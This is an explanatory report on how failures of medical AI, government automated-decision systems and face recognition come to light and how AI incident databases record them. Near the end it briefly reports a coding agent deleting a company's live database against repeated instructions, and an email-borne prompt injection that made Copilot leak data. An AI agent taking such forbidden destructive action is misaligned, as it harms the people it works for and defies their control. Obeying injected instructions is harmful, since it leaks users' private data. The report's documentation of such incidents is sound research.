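A recall is a stronger warning than a report in a database, because the manufacturer has to correct or remove the product and normally contacts its customers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%) by the end of that period.

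Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. This figure probably understates how long it takes to find faults, because it covers only devices that manufacturers had already recalled. A device authorised in 2023 with a fault that takes three years to find would count as having no recall.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports of problems. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they may have missed some reports because they matched records by product and manufacturer name. If the figure is roughly right, a hospital that watched all these databases would have had no warning for about half of the devices before the recall. Manufacturers must have learned of those faults in other ways, perhaps from their own tests or customers' calls.

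Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. Hardware adds parts that can break, but people also tend to notice when it breaks, so the low rate for software may partly reflect faults that nobody has found.

In the same study, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one, so the lack of such a study may be a warning sign for buyers. With only 43 recalls, however, the difference is uncertain after accounting for other features of the devices. Among the recalled devices, the most common reported problems concerned how people used them (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and unexpected output (10). A software update may not fix a problem with how people use a device, and another hospital could repeat that problem with a different product.

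Learning from recalls and reports in other countries is even harder. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 regulatory databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices used AI. Some were closed to the public, and regulators typically kept approvals, adverse events and recalls in separate places. The same product could also have different names in different countries, so an Irish hospital checking whether its scan-reading software had failed in Australia might not know which name to search for.

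Ong and colleagues got around these problems by starting with AI devices they already knew, looking up others with similar product codes and screening the results by hand, work that a hospital safety officer is unlikely to have time for. They also tried automated text analysis, but it was not accurate enough.

### Asking hospitals about AI

Hospital incident reports can cover AI tools that are not medical devices. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, October 2025) describes a preliminary search of Pennsylvania's event reports for events that AI had caused, detected or helped to prevent. Taylor calls the sample limited and does not give its size, so the findings cannot show how often such events occur.

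The reports mainly involved AI that predicted when patients would leave their beds, interpreted data from patient monitors, read medical images or transcribed dictated notes. In most of them, AI helped detect or prevent a problem, for example by finding something on an image that a person had missed. In several others, it correctly warned that a patient was about to get up, but staff could not reach the bedside before the patient fell.

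In a few cases AI contributed to the event, sometimes by misreading an image. In another case, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to spot an urgent finding. Michigan had a similar flood of sepsis alerts.

The reports probably overstate the share of cases in which AI helped. When AI finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, whoever writes the report knows that AI was involved. If both miss the fracture, nothing prompts anyone to mention AI. Taylor warns that staff may not know a tool uses AI, and that a wrong recommendation may go unnoticed until much later. The Patient Safety Authority now asks staff to write "AI" in the report and name the software.

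Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its safety reporting form. According to Joyce and colleagues, an AI specialist and the people responsible for the tool then join the usual safety review. The flag should help when somebody suspects that AI was involved in an event. For other events, reviewers could check the hospital's list of AI tools to see which were in use on the ward.

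ECRI's survey asked people directly instead of using the reporting form. Nearly a third of the 124 respondents had seen an AI output they believed was wrong, and 9%, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey did not measure what share of AI outputs were wrong or what share of patients were affected, and it had too few respondents to estimate a national rate. Still, about 11 people reporting errors that affected patients or care decisions in such a small survey suggests that these errors are not very rare.

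ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting device problems since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a way to report AI problems specifically. It accepts reports of wrong outputs and near misses from any AI tool used in care, including tools outside the FDA's rules. By November, AI reports had begun to arrive, according to ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), which does not give a number.

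### Voluntary, blinded reports

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include more than 200 health systems, have proposed another way to share lessons from AI errors. Their joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, is dated 17 September 2025 (AHA, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). It recommends seven practices, one of which is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of safety events involving AI.

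Under this proposal, a hospital first records the event in its own incident system, as it would a drug error. It then removes details that identify patients and sends the report to an independent body, such as a patient safety organisation. That body looks for patterns and shares lessons without naming the hospital. If the tool is a regulated device, the hospital should also report the event through the FDA's channels. The guidance argues that a voluntary system would spread lessons without a regulatory burden that might hold back innovation.

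Blinding may make a hospital more willing to report an embarrassing failure, but it also prevents other hospitals from calling to ask which settings it used or how sick its patients were. If the published lesson leaves out those details, it will have the same weakness as a MAUDE report with no location.

More than a year later, neither organisation appears to have published any counts or lessons from blinded reports. Hospitals may be sending confidential reports, so the idea has not necessarily failed, but there are few signs that it has become a priority. The guidance cited CHAI's planned Health AI Registry as an example of how voluntary reporting could work. In CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026), the registry instead holds "model cards", which describe AI products, and gives vendors and health systems a common way to submit information. The description does not mention safety events.

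The Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification in early June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five main areas and the eight elements of CHAI's accompanying playbooks. Neither list has a heading for blinded reporting, though the detailed standards could still include it. By August, Hackensack Meridian Health had become the first health system to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*).

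### Measuring performance without waiting for reports

Poor calibration and drift show up only across many patients, so better incident forms will not catch most cases. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that is better suited to these errors. According to Joyce and colleagues, hospitals automatically send it results from certain AI tools, and each hospital learns how its own tools are performing. Because the registry combines data from many hospitals, it can detect a decline sooner than one hospital could, even if no nurse or doctor suspects a problem.

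Reviewing a sample of outputs can also provide an error rate, which incident reports lack. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, or 7.8%, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. Counting bad outputs therefore shows where to look for harm to patients but does not measure it.

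Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about important changes in a device's training data or conditions of use. Schabacker said in November 2026 that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part but has not announced a timetable.

### How the sepsis lesson travelled

Epic supplied its sepsis model to hospitals as part of its medical record software, without FDA clearance as a device. The model calculated scores and sent alerts as its designers intended, so a hospital checking for malfunctions would not have found any.

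The Michigan accuracy study found the problem by comparing the model's scores with patients' outcomes. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 of the 38,455 hospital stays, of which 843 (about one in eight) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Someone reviewing a single missed case could have attributed it to an unusual patient or a slow doctor.

| Date | Event | Approximate years since release |
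|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Epic releases the model | 0 |
| October 2019 | The period covered by Michigan's accuracy study ends | 1 |
| April 2020 | Michigan pauses the alerts | 2 |
| June 2021 | The accuracy study appears | 3 |
| 2022 | Epic releases a revised version | 4 |
| August 2025 | 95 organisations use the revised version; more than 100 still use the original | 7 |
| 2026 | A comparison in four health systems finds the revised version better at each | 8 |

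Other hospitals learned the lesson about accuracy from a journal article. Unlike most MAUDE reports, the article named the hospital and gave the numbers of patients, missed cases and false alerts. But publication was slow. The data existed 20 months before the article appeared and six months before Michigan paused the alerts. The article also depended on researchers choosing to check the product.

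Epic then released a revised version that addressed earlier criticisms. Outside studies may have influenced the company, though it might have revised the model anyway. Nobody recalled the original, so each customer had to decide whether to switch. About three years after the new version's release, fewer than half of the organisations using either version had the new one, if the two groups in the August 2025 figures do not overlap.

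Some of the other hospitals had reason to wait. The original version worked better in some hospitals than at Michigan, and the comparison of the two versions did not appear until 2026. Before then, a cautious hospital had to rely on more limited evidence or run both versions on its own patients.

Some hospitals may have heard about the problem well before the article appeared. Joyce and colleagues list Epic's user groups among the forums where health systems share their experience with AI tools. Another hospital could have learned of the problem there within weeks of Michigan's decision to pause the alerts. But these conversations leave little public record, and hospitals that use another company's record software would have had no reason to attend.

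## Automated errors in government agencies

A benefits agency in one state does not have to follow rulings from another, and no database like MAUDE records its mistakes. If one agency's software wrongly accuses people of fraud, other agencies may hear about it from an auditor, an ombudsman, a public inquiry, a lawsuit, a newspaper, a shared software supplier or a colleague who has changed jobs. Few of these sources are meant to warn other agencies, and the warning usually comes after the software has harmed many people.

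### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases. People the system had accused later sued, and a 2018 ruling in their lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out their account of how it worked.

MiDAS took a worker's total wages for a quarter, spread them evenly over the weeks and compared the result with what the worker had declared for each week. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in five weeks, loses the job and truthfully declares no earnings for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The formula gives

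$6,500 ÷ 13 weeks = $500 a week

so the worker seems to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks without work.

The system then sent an online questionnaire, sometimes to an account the person no longer used. If the person didn't reply within ten days, or picked certain answers, the system automatically found that they had committed fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. If the worker in the example had received $300 a week for the eight weeks, they would owe $2,400 + 4 × $2,400 = $12,000.

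MiDAS did this with fixed sequences of if-then rules, not machine learning. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling, describes them as "logic trees". People chose the rules, and the software applied them to tens of thousands of cases.

The best-known error figure appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of these cases and found the system wrong in 93% of those it reviewed. The final review, which the agency described in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered more cases and produced a lower figure.

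| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so the error was calling them frauds. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases from those the computer decided alone, so the table cannot show how much the investigators helped. But they were wrong in 44% of their cases, which is a poor result for a safeguard.

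### Who found the fault in Michigan

People who appealed saw the problem first. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes lawyers discovering that the agency could not produce evidence for its accusations. *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016) reports that more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge by April 2015. The Detroit Metro Times published "Criminalizing the Unemployed" that July, and in August the agency stopped issuing fraud findings automatically.

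The state auditor's report on MiDAS came out in February 2016, 28 months after the automatic fraud findings began and six months after they ended. It gave critics official figures to quote. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the report's finding that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. In a 2017 statement by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan UIA to improve customer service as part of effort to become more effective*, the director of its parent agency credited the auditor, state lawmakers and US Representative Sander Levin with identifying problems.

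An earlier audit had pushed the agency in the opposite direction. Carr recounts that around 2010 the auditor found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The state was also short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and the agency turned to automation. Nobody was yet counting false accusations, so an agency elsewhere that read only this first audit might have copied Michigan's mistake.

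Compensation took much longer than the repair. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. Carr also says Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho have had similar trouble with automated systems.

### Four ways a policy spreads

Political scientists call the spread of policies from one government to another policy diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four mechanisms:

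- In *learning*, officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded.
- In *economic competition*, they consider whether they would lose business to their neighbours, or gain it.
- In *imitation*, they copy a government they want to resemble, without regard to the results.
- In *coercion*, another government pressures them or overrides their choice. In the United States this usually comes from a higher level of government.

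They illustrate learning with a failure, in which somebody sees another person touch a hot burner and then stays away from it. They illustrate imitation with a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

Shipan and Volden tested the mechanisms on the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people. They recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants and limited young people's access to cigarettes. For each year a city lacked one of these rules, they estimated its odds of adopting that rule. They accounted for factors such as the city's population, income and education, and the state's smoking rate.

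The table shows the effect of each mechanism when all four are in the same model, calculated from the coefficients in the study.

| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in a city's odds of adopting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Ten percentage points more of the state's population living in cities with the rule | 38% higher |
| Competition | Three nearby cities of equal size without the rule | 9% lower |
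| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the rule | 58% higher |
| Coercion | The state has its own law | 29% lower |
| Coercion | The state forbids local rules | 94% lower |

When Shipan and Volden tested imitation by itself, a city's odds of adopting a rule roughly tripled if the nearest bigger city had one. Most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for learning, so a researcher who looks only at neighbours can easily mistake learning for imitation. After two years, the effect of imitation had fallen by almost half, while the effects of learning and competition had fallen by less than a quarter. Larger cities were better at learning and relied less on imitation, probably because they have more professional staff.

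The study treated other cities' smoking restrictions as an "opportunity to learn" but didn't observe whether anyone learned from them. This measure was reasonable because the restrictions generally worked and cities rarely repealed them. It would be misleading for a system like MiDAS. In 2014 an official in another state could have counted Michigan as a successful adopter, because the accusations had not yet become a scandal.

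### Which mechanisms carry bad news

Governments can learn from one another's failures if the results are visible. Volden tested this in *Failures*, a study of welfare-to-work policies in the 50 US states from 1997 to 2002. It paired states that had the same policy and counted the policy as failing in one state if it did badly there on employing welfare recipients, reducing welfare rolls or reducing poverty. When the policy failed in one state, the other was much more likely to abandon it, especially if the two were ideologically similar and the state still deciding had a professional legislature. In *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, published by the University of Virginia's Batten School, Volden makes the stronger claim that states learn this way "only if" their legislatures are highly professional.

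This is better evidence about agencies than the smoking study, but the results of welfare policy were easy to observe because states already count jobs, welfare recipients and poor households. States do not routinely publish the share of fraud accusations that turn out to be false, so other states have no figure to follow until an auditor or a court produces one.

When agencies imitate each other, they copy a system without looking at its results. Imitation could spread the lesson of a failure only if a respected agency publicly dropped the system, since others might then drop it too. Competition seems to do little to spread lessons about benefits errors, because an agency loses no customers when it falsely accuses claimants. It may even gain money. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and the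 legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

Coercion can spread a lesson to every agency at once. On 1 October 2015, less than two months after Michigan stopped its automatic findings, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) told every state's agency that staff must decide whether somebody committed fraud, because this requires judging credibility and intent. States depend on federal grants to run these programmes, so they had good reason to comply. The letter did not mention Michigan, so other states received the rule without the example that would have shown them why it mattered. The timing alone does not prove that Michigan prompted the letter.

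In 2017, the U.S. Department of Labor answered states' questions with more specific follow-up guidance, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*. It said that a state with only quarterly wage figures generally could not spread them over the weeks of the quarter, and that fraud findings could never be fully automated. At least one state had asked whether the department would check vendors' products against the rules. The department declined, so each state had to check for itself, even if several had bought the same software.

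A vendor is well placed to pass on a lesson because it hears from all its customers and can change the product for each of them. It also has reasons to keep quiet, since a written warning to other customers might give their lawyers evidence against it. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the judge in the Michigan case held the agency ultimately responsible but saw enough evidence that one vendor, FAST Enterprises, had contributed to the faults.

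People who move between agencies also carry lessons. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) lists bureaucrats, activists and business people among those who spread lessons this way. Michigan hired the former head of Utah's unemployment programme to run its own, and asked a national centre set up by the state agencies' association and the Labor Department to review its procedures. These steps brought good practice into Michigan. It is harder to tell whether they also carried Michigan's experience to other states, because such conversations leave few public records.

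### Robodebt and the rulings nobody had to read

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made nearly the same arithmetical error as MiDAS. It took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over fortnights and sent debt notices to those who seemed to have earned more than they declared. Like MiDAS, it used a fixed rule rather than machine learning. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

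By the time Robodebt was fully running, Michigan had ended its automatic findings and its auditor had published its report. US guidance against spreading quarterly wages was also available in 2017, and an Australian official who searched for problems with averaging could have found it. However, a foreign example might have changed little, because Australian officials already had legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

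They also had warnings from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a government minister puts the number of tribunal cases against income averaging at 424 or more. The scheme continued until late 2019.

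These rulings did not spread as court precedents do, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level. The cases would have become public at a higher level if the government had appealed, but it did not. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the later inquiry found this had shielded the department from bad publicity. Unlike a company that must pay for the other side's agreement when it settles to avoid a precedent, the Australian government could keep a defeat quiet by accepting it in one person's case and carrying on with everybody else's.

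The manager of the branch that handled appeals told the inquiry that she had not read the key ruling, and that 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. But at ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 2,170 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Someone also needed to be responsible for passing the important ones to senior staff.

### What a public inquiry can do

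The government set up a Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme, which could compel witnesses to testify and hand over documents, and it reported in July 2023. This power mattered because several oversight bodies had already looked at the scheme while it was running and had not stopped it, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

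The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended fixing the channels that had failed. It said departments should have a system for identifying important tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention, and the tribunal's successor should publish first-level decisions that raise significant points of law. It also said agency heads should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government. Finally, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

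The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet sent interested agencies a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's final report on the morning of its release. The financial regulator, APRA, pays no benefits but also prepared an overview, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations assigned a team to go through the recommendations and judged that 39 of them applied to it.

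In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system in that department had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. The law had changed to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the system kept cancelling them without that step. The cancellations began before the Royal Commission reported, so its report could not have prevented them all, but they continued for about a year afterwards, even though the department had read the report closely.

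In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. On automation, it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. More than two years later, member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for such a law in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. RNZ (2025) puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

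### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch case partly involved machine learning. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model trained on past cases to select applications for childcare benefits for officials to check. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found its use discriminatory.

The model was used to select whom to examine, but much of the harm came afterwards, from officials' actions and the law. Under a strict reading of the rules, parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Thousands of families fell into debt. Parents would still have been exposed to that rule if the model had been perfectly accurate.

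The highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until October 2019. Lower courts followed it when parents appealed, so precedent spread the error. The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in August 2017, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept investigating. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the following month, more than three years after the ombudsman's report.

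### Face recognition in Detroit and elsewhere

Face-recognition software uses machine learning to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database and return the closest matches. A close match may still be the wrong person. In a hypothetical example, if a database holds a million people and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000, a search will produce about ten false matches. Even if the software also finds the culprit, each match has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

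In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry security camera image with his old driving licence photo. A security contractor, who had seen only the video, then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. This second identification was barely independent of the first, because the software selects people who look like the person in the video.

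The New York Times reported the case in June 2020. That month Detroit's police chief estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The department tightened its rules, but in February 2023 it arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. The city accepted court-enforceable limits only in June 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or go from a match to a photo line-up without other evidence.

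Other police departments could have known about Williams's arrest, which made national news, but some later repeated the error. In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a Louisiana warrant based on a false face-recognition match. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. New York police made another wrongful arrest that April. No national body counts face-recognition searches, so nobody can say whether such arrests have become rarer per search.

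### Fixed rules, machine learning and the same mistake

| Case | Technology | Early warning | Major response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Fixed rules | Appeals backlog, by April 2015 | Automatic findings end, August 2015 |
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | Tribunal rulings, from 2016 | Scheme ends, 2019 |
| Dutch benefits | Machine learning to select cases, then officials | Ombudsman, August 2017 | Government resigns, January 2021 |
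| Detroit police | Machine learning | Williams's arrest, January 2020 | Enforceable limits, June 2024 |

The dates are only a rough guide, since the people affected knew of each problem earlier, but the dates suggest that the first clear warning was rarely enough.

Michigan's technical repair of MiDAS would do little to help an agency with a machine-learning system. Anyone who reads the MiDAS formula can see why it fails for a person who worked for five weeks out of thirteen. The errors of a face-recognition system cannot be found by reading its code, so an agency has to test the system on many faces.

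The administrative mistake was much the same, however, because in each case officials treated a computer-generated suspicion as proof and left the accused person to disprove it. The Royal Commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of the human element from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did". The other cases show that human involvement is not enough to prevent such harm. Michigan's investigators upheld thousands of false accusations, Dutch officials enforced a ruinous rule, and detectives made the arrests in Detroit.

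A better rule is to require evidence that does not come from the computer. The U.S. Department of Labor told unemployment agencies that a database match was not enough to establish an overpayment, even after they checked it against another database. They had to ask the employer or the claimant. About seven years later, after a lawsuit, Detroit accepted a similar principle for its police. Police have no reason to read letters about unemployment insurance, so even a clear and public lesson may not reach other parts of government.

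### Public registers of government AI

Governments have begun to publish lists of the AI systems they use. A presidential order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to make annual inventories. Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found 15 incomplete or inaccurate.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new rules that kept the inventories and set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and give the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements unless a senior official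 grants a waiver.

These rules would have done little about the American cases above because they bind federal agencies, and those systems belonged to the state of Michigan and the city of Detroit. The definition of AI is another gap. The 2024 rules, which these replaced, expressly excluded systems that follow only human-written rules, so a federal agency could have run a copy of MiDAS without listing it. An inventory meant to prevent another Robodebt should include any software, however simple, that decides or strongly influences a person's case.

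Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to algorithmic tools, not only machine learning. Each record covers what a tool does, why the department uses it, what data it draws on and what risks the department has identified. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025, departments and other bodies had published only 33 records, according to a March 2025 report by the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending for Parliament.

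Both registers mainly describe systems, and neither requires agencies to publish an account of each failure. They could still help agencies learn from one another. If a council discovers that its fraud software flags the wrong people, a complete register would show which other bodies use the same product, and an official could contact them the same day. This only works if the entries name the supplier and version, and if somebody keeps them up to date. Recording any suspension of the system, with the date and reason, would take an agency little work and would help others know what to ask about.

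## What AI incident databases collect and who uses them

AI incident databases are public and list AI failures in any sector, unlike government registers, which list AI systems whether or not they have failed. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor created with money from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics, media and civil society groups. The database was modelled on aviation, where public accident investigations help airlines avoid one another's mistakes.

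Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023) reviewed four such databases in *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* and found that all were aimed mainly at people who develop or manage AI systems. One of the four went offline, and another seems to have added nothing after June 2021.

### From a news story to a record

In August 2026 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that an AI scribe used at a patient's appointment with a urologist had made up a claim that the patient was taking illegal drugs. The AI Incident Database added the story as entry 1695 about five weeks later.

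In the database, a "report" is a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An "incident" is the editors' short account of an event, with all the reports about it attached. If another newspaper covered the urology appointment, or the patient sued, the editors would add a report but not a second incident.

Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and an editor then decides whether it describes an incident. In the current rules, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions:

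- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Third, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The scribe case passes this test because the answer is clearly no, since the scribe invented the claim.

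An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Editors also normally exclude made-up output that never leaves a private draft. If the urologist had deleted the false claim before saving the notes, the error would probably not have qualified, although a hospital's safety team would want to know about it.

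For each incident, the editors write a title and a description of about 500 characters, choose a date, and tag the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system. If a hazard has not yet led to a specific event, they file it as an "issue".

Other groups have added more detailed labels. One set, from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones. Another covers a system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had the first set of labels and 188 had the second. Filtering the database by technical cause would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the incidents.

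### Matching reports automatically

Editors match new reports to existing incidents by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could help by ranking all known incidents by their similarity to a new report. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists.

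The program ranked the right incident among its top three for 98% of the test reports, compared with 58% for an ordinary keyword search. When the program used only titles, the figure was 77%. In a separate test, Russo and colleagues trained the program on growing batches of reports in date order. Its success rate rose from 92% with the smallest batch to 95% with the largest, but dipped to 88% in between.

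Each report in the test already belonged to a known incident, but an editor must also recognise when a report describes a new one. This is harder when, for example, two similar cars have crashed in similar ways. Russo and colleagues did not test the program in the editors' daily work.

Finding new stories depends heavily on one person, and even a perfect matching program would not do that work. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, roughly half the total, and the next named contributor with 93.

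### Five databases compared

Other collections overlap with the AI Incident Database. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor groups related news stories into events. The AIAAIC Repository, founded in 2019 and run from Britain, covers controversies over AI, algorithms and automation. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from the AI Incident Database and relabels them.

The newest of the five covers AI agents, which act through software tools or machinery instead of only producing text. To build it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

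| | Source of records | Treatment of events without harm | Main labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, mostly news | Near misses are incidents; other hazards are issues | Developer, deployer, people harmed, system |
| OECD monitor | Clusters of news stories | Listed as hazards | Type of harm, severity, people affected, place |
| AIAAIC | Public sources, mainly the press | Potential harm can count as an incident | Risk, harm, sector, system |
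| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | Follows the AI Incident Database | Cause, area of risk, severity |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | Included, but labelled as demonstrations | Agent's role, type of attack or failure, safeguards |

Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697 by September 2026, though there may be slightly fewer incidents because editors merge duplicates. AIAAIC had nearly 1,200 entries in November 2023. The MIT tracker labels incidents from the AI Incident Database but adds no new ones, so combining the two totals would count the same failures twice.

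AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event that "becomes public" (quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, 2025). A prediction model that slowly gets worse inside a hospital meets neither condition.

The events a database includes can also change its apparent findings. In July 2025 a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Kumar and colleagues include both events but record harm only from the deletion.

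Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved actual harm. The share was 89% (179 of 202) for attacks and accidents in real use, and 2% (5 of 285) for vulnerabilities that researchers reported or demonstrated. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall share would fall even if agents were no safer.

### One flawed model in 50 hospitals

Suppose 50 hospitals use the same sepsis model, and it often misses the disease at all of them. In one case, a newspaper reports on a study that found the pattern but identified no patients. In the other, 50 local newspapers each name a patient the model harmed. The table shows how each database would probably record the failure in both cases under its published rules.

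| | One story about a study | 50 stories about named patients |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One issue, no incidents | One incident with 49 "variants", or up to 50 incidents |
| OECD monitor | One hazard, or one incident if the story establishes harm | One or more incidents, depending on how it groups the stories |
| AIAAIC | One issue | One or more incidents |
| MIT tracker | Nothing, unless the editors of the AI Incident Database record an incident | Follows the AI Incident Database |
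| Agent Incident Registry | Nothing, because the model is not an agent | Nothing |

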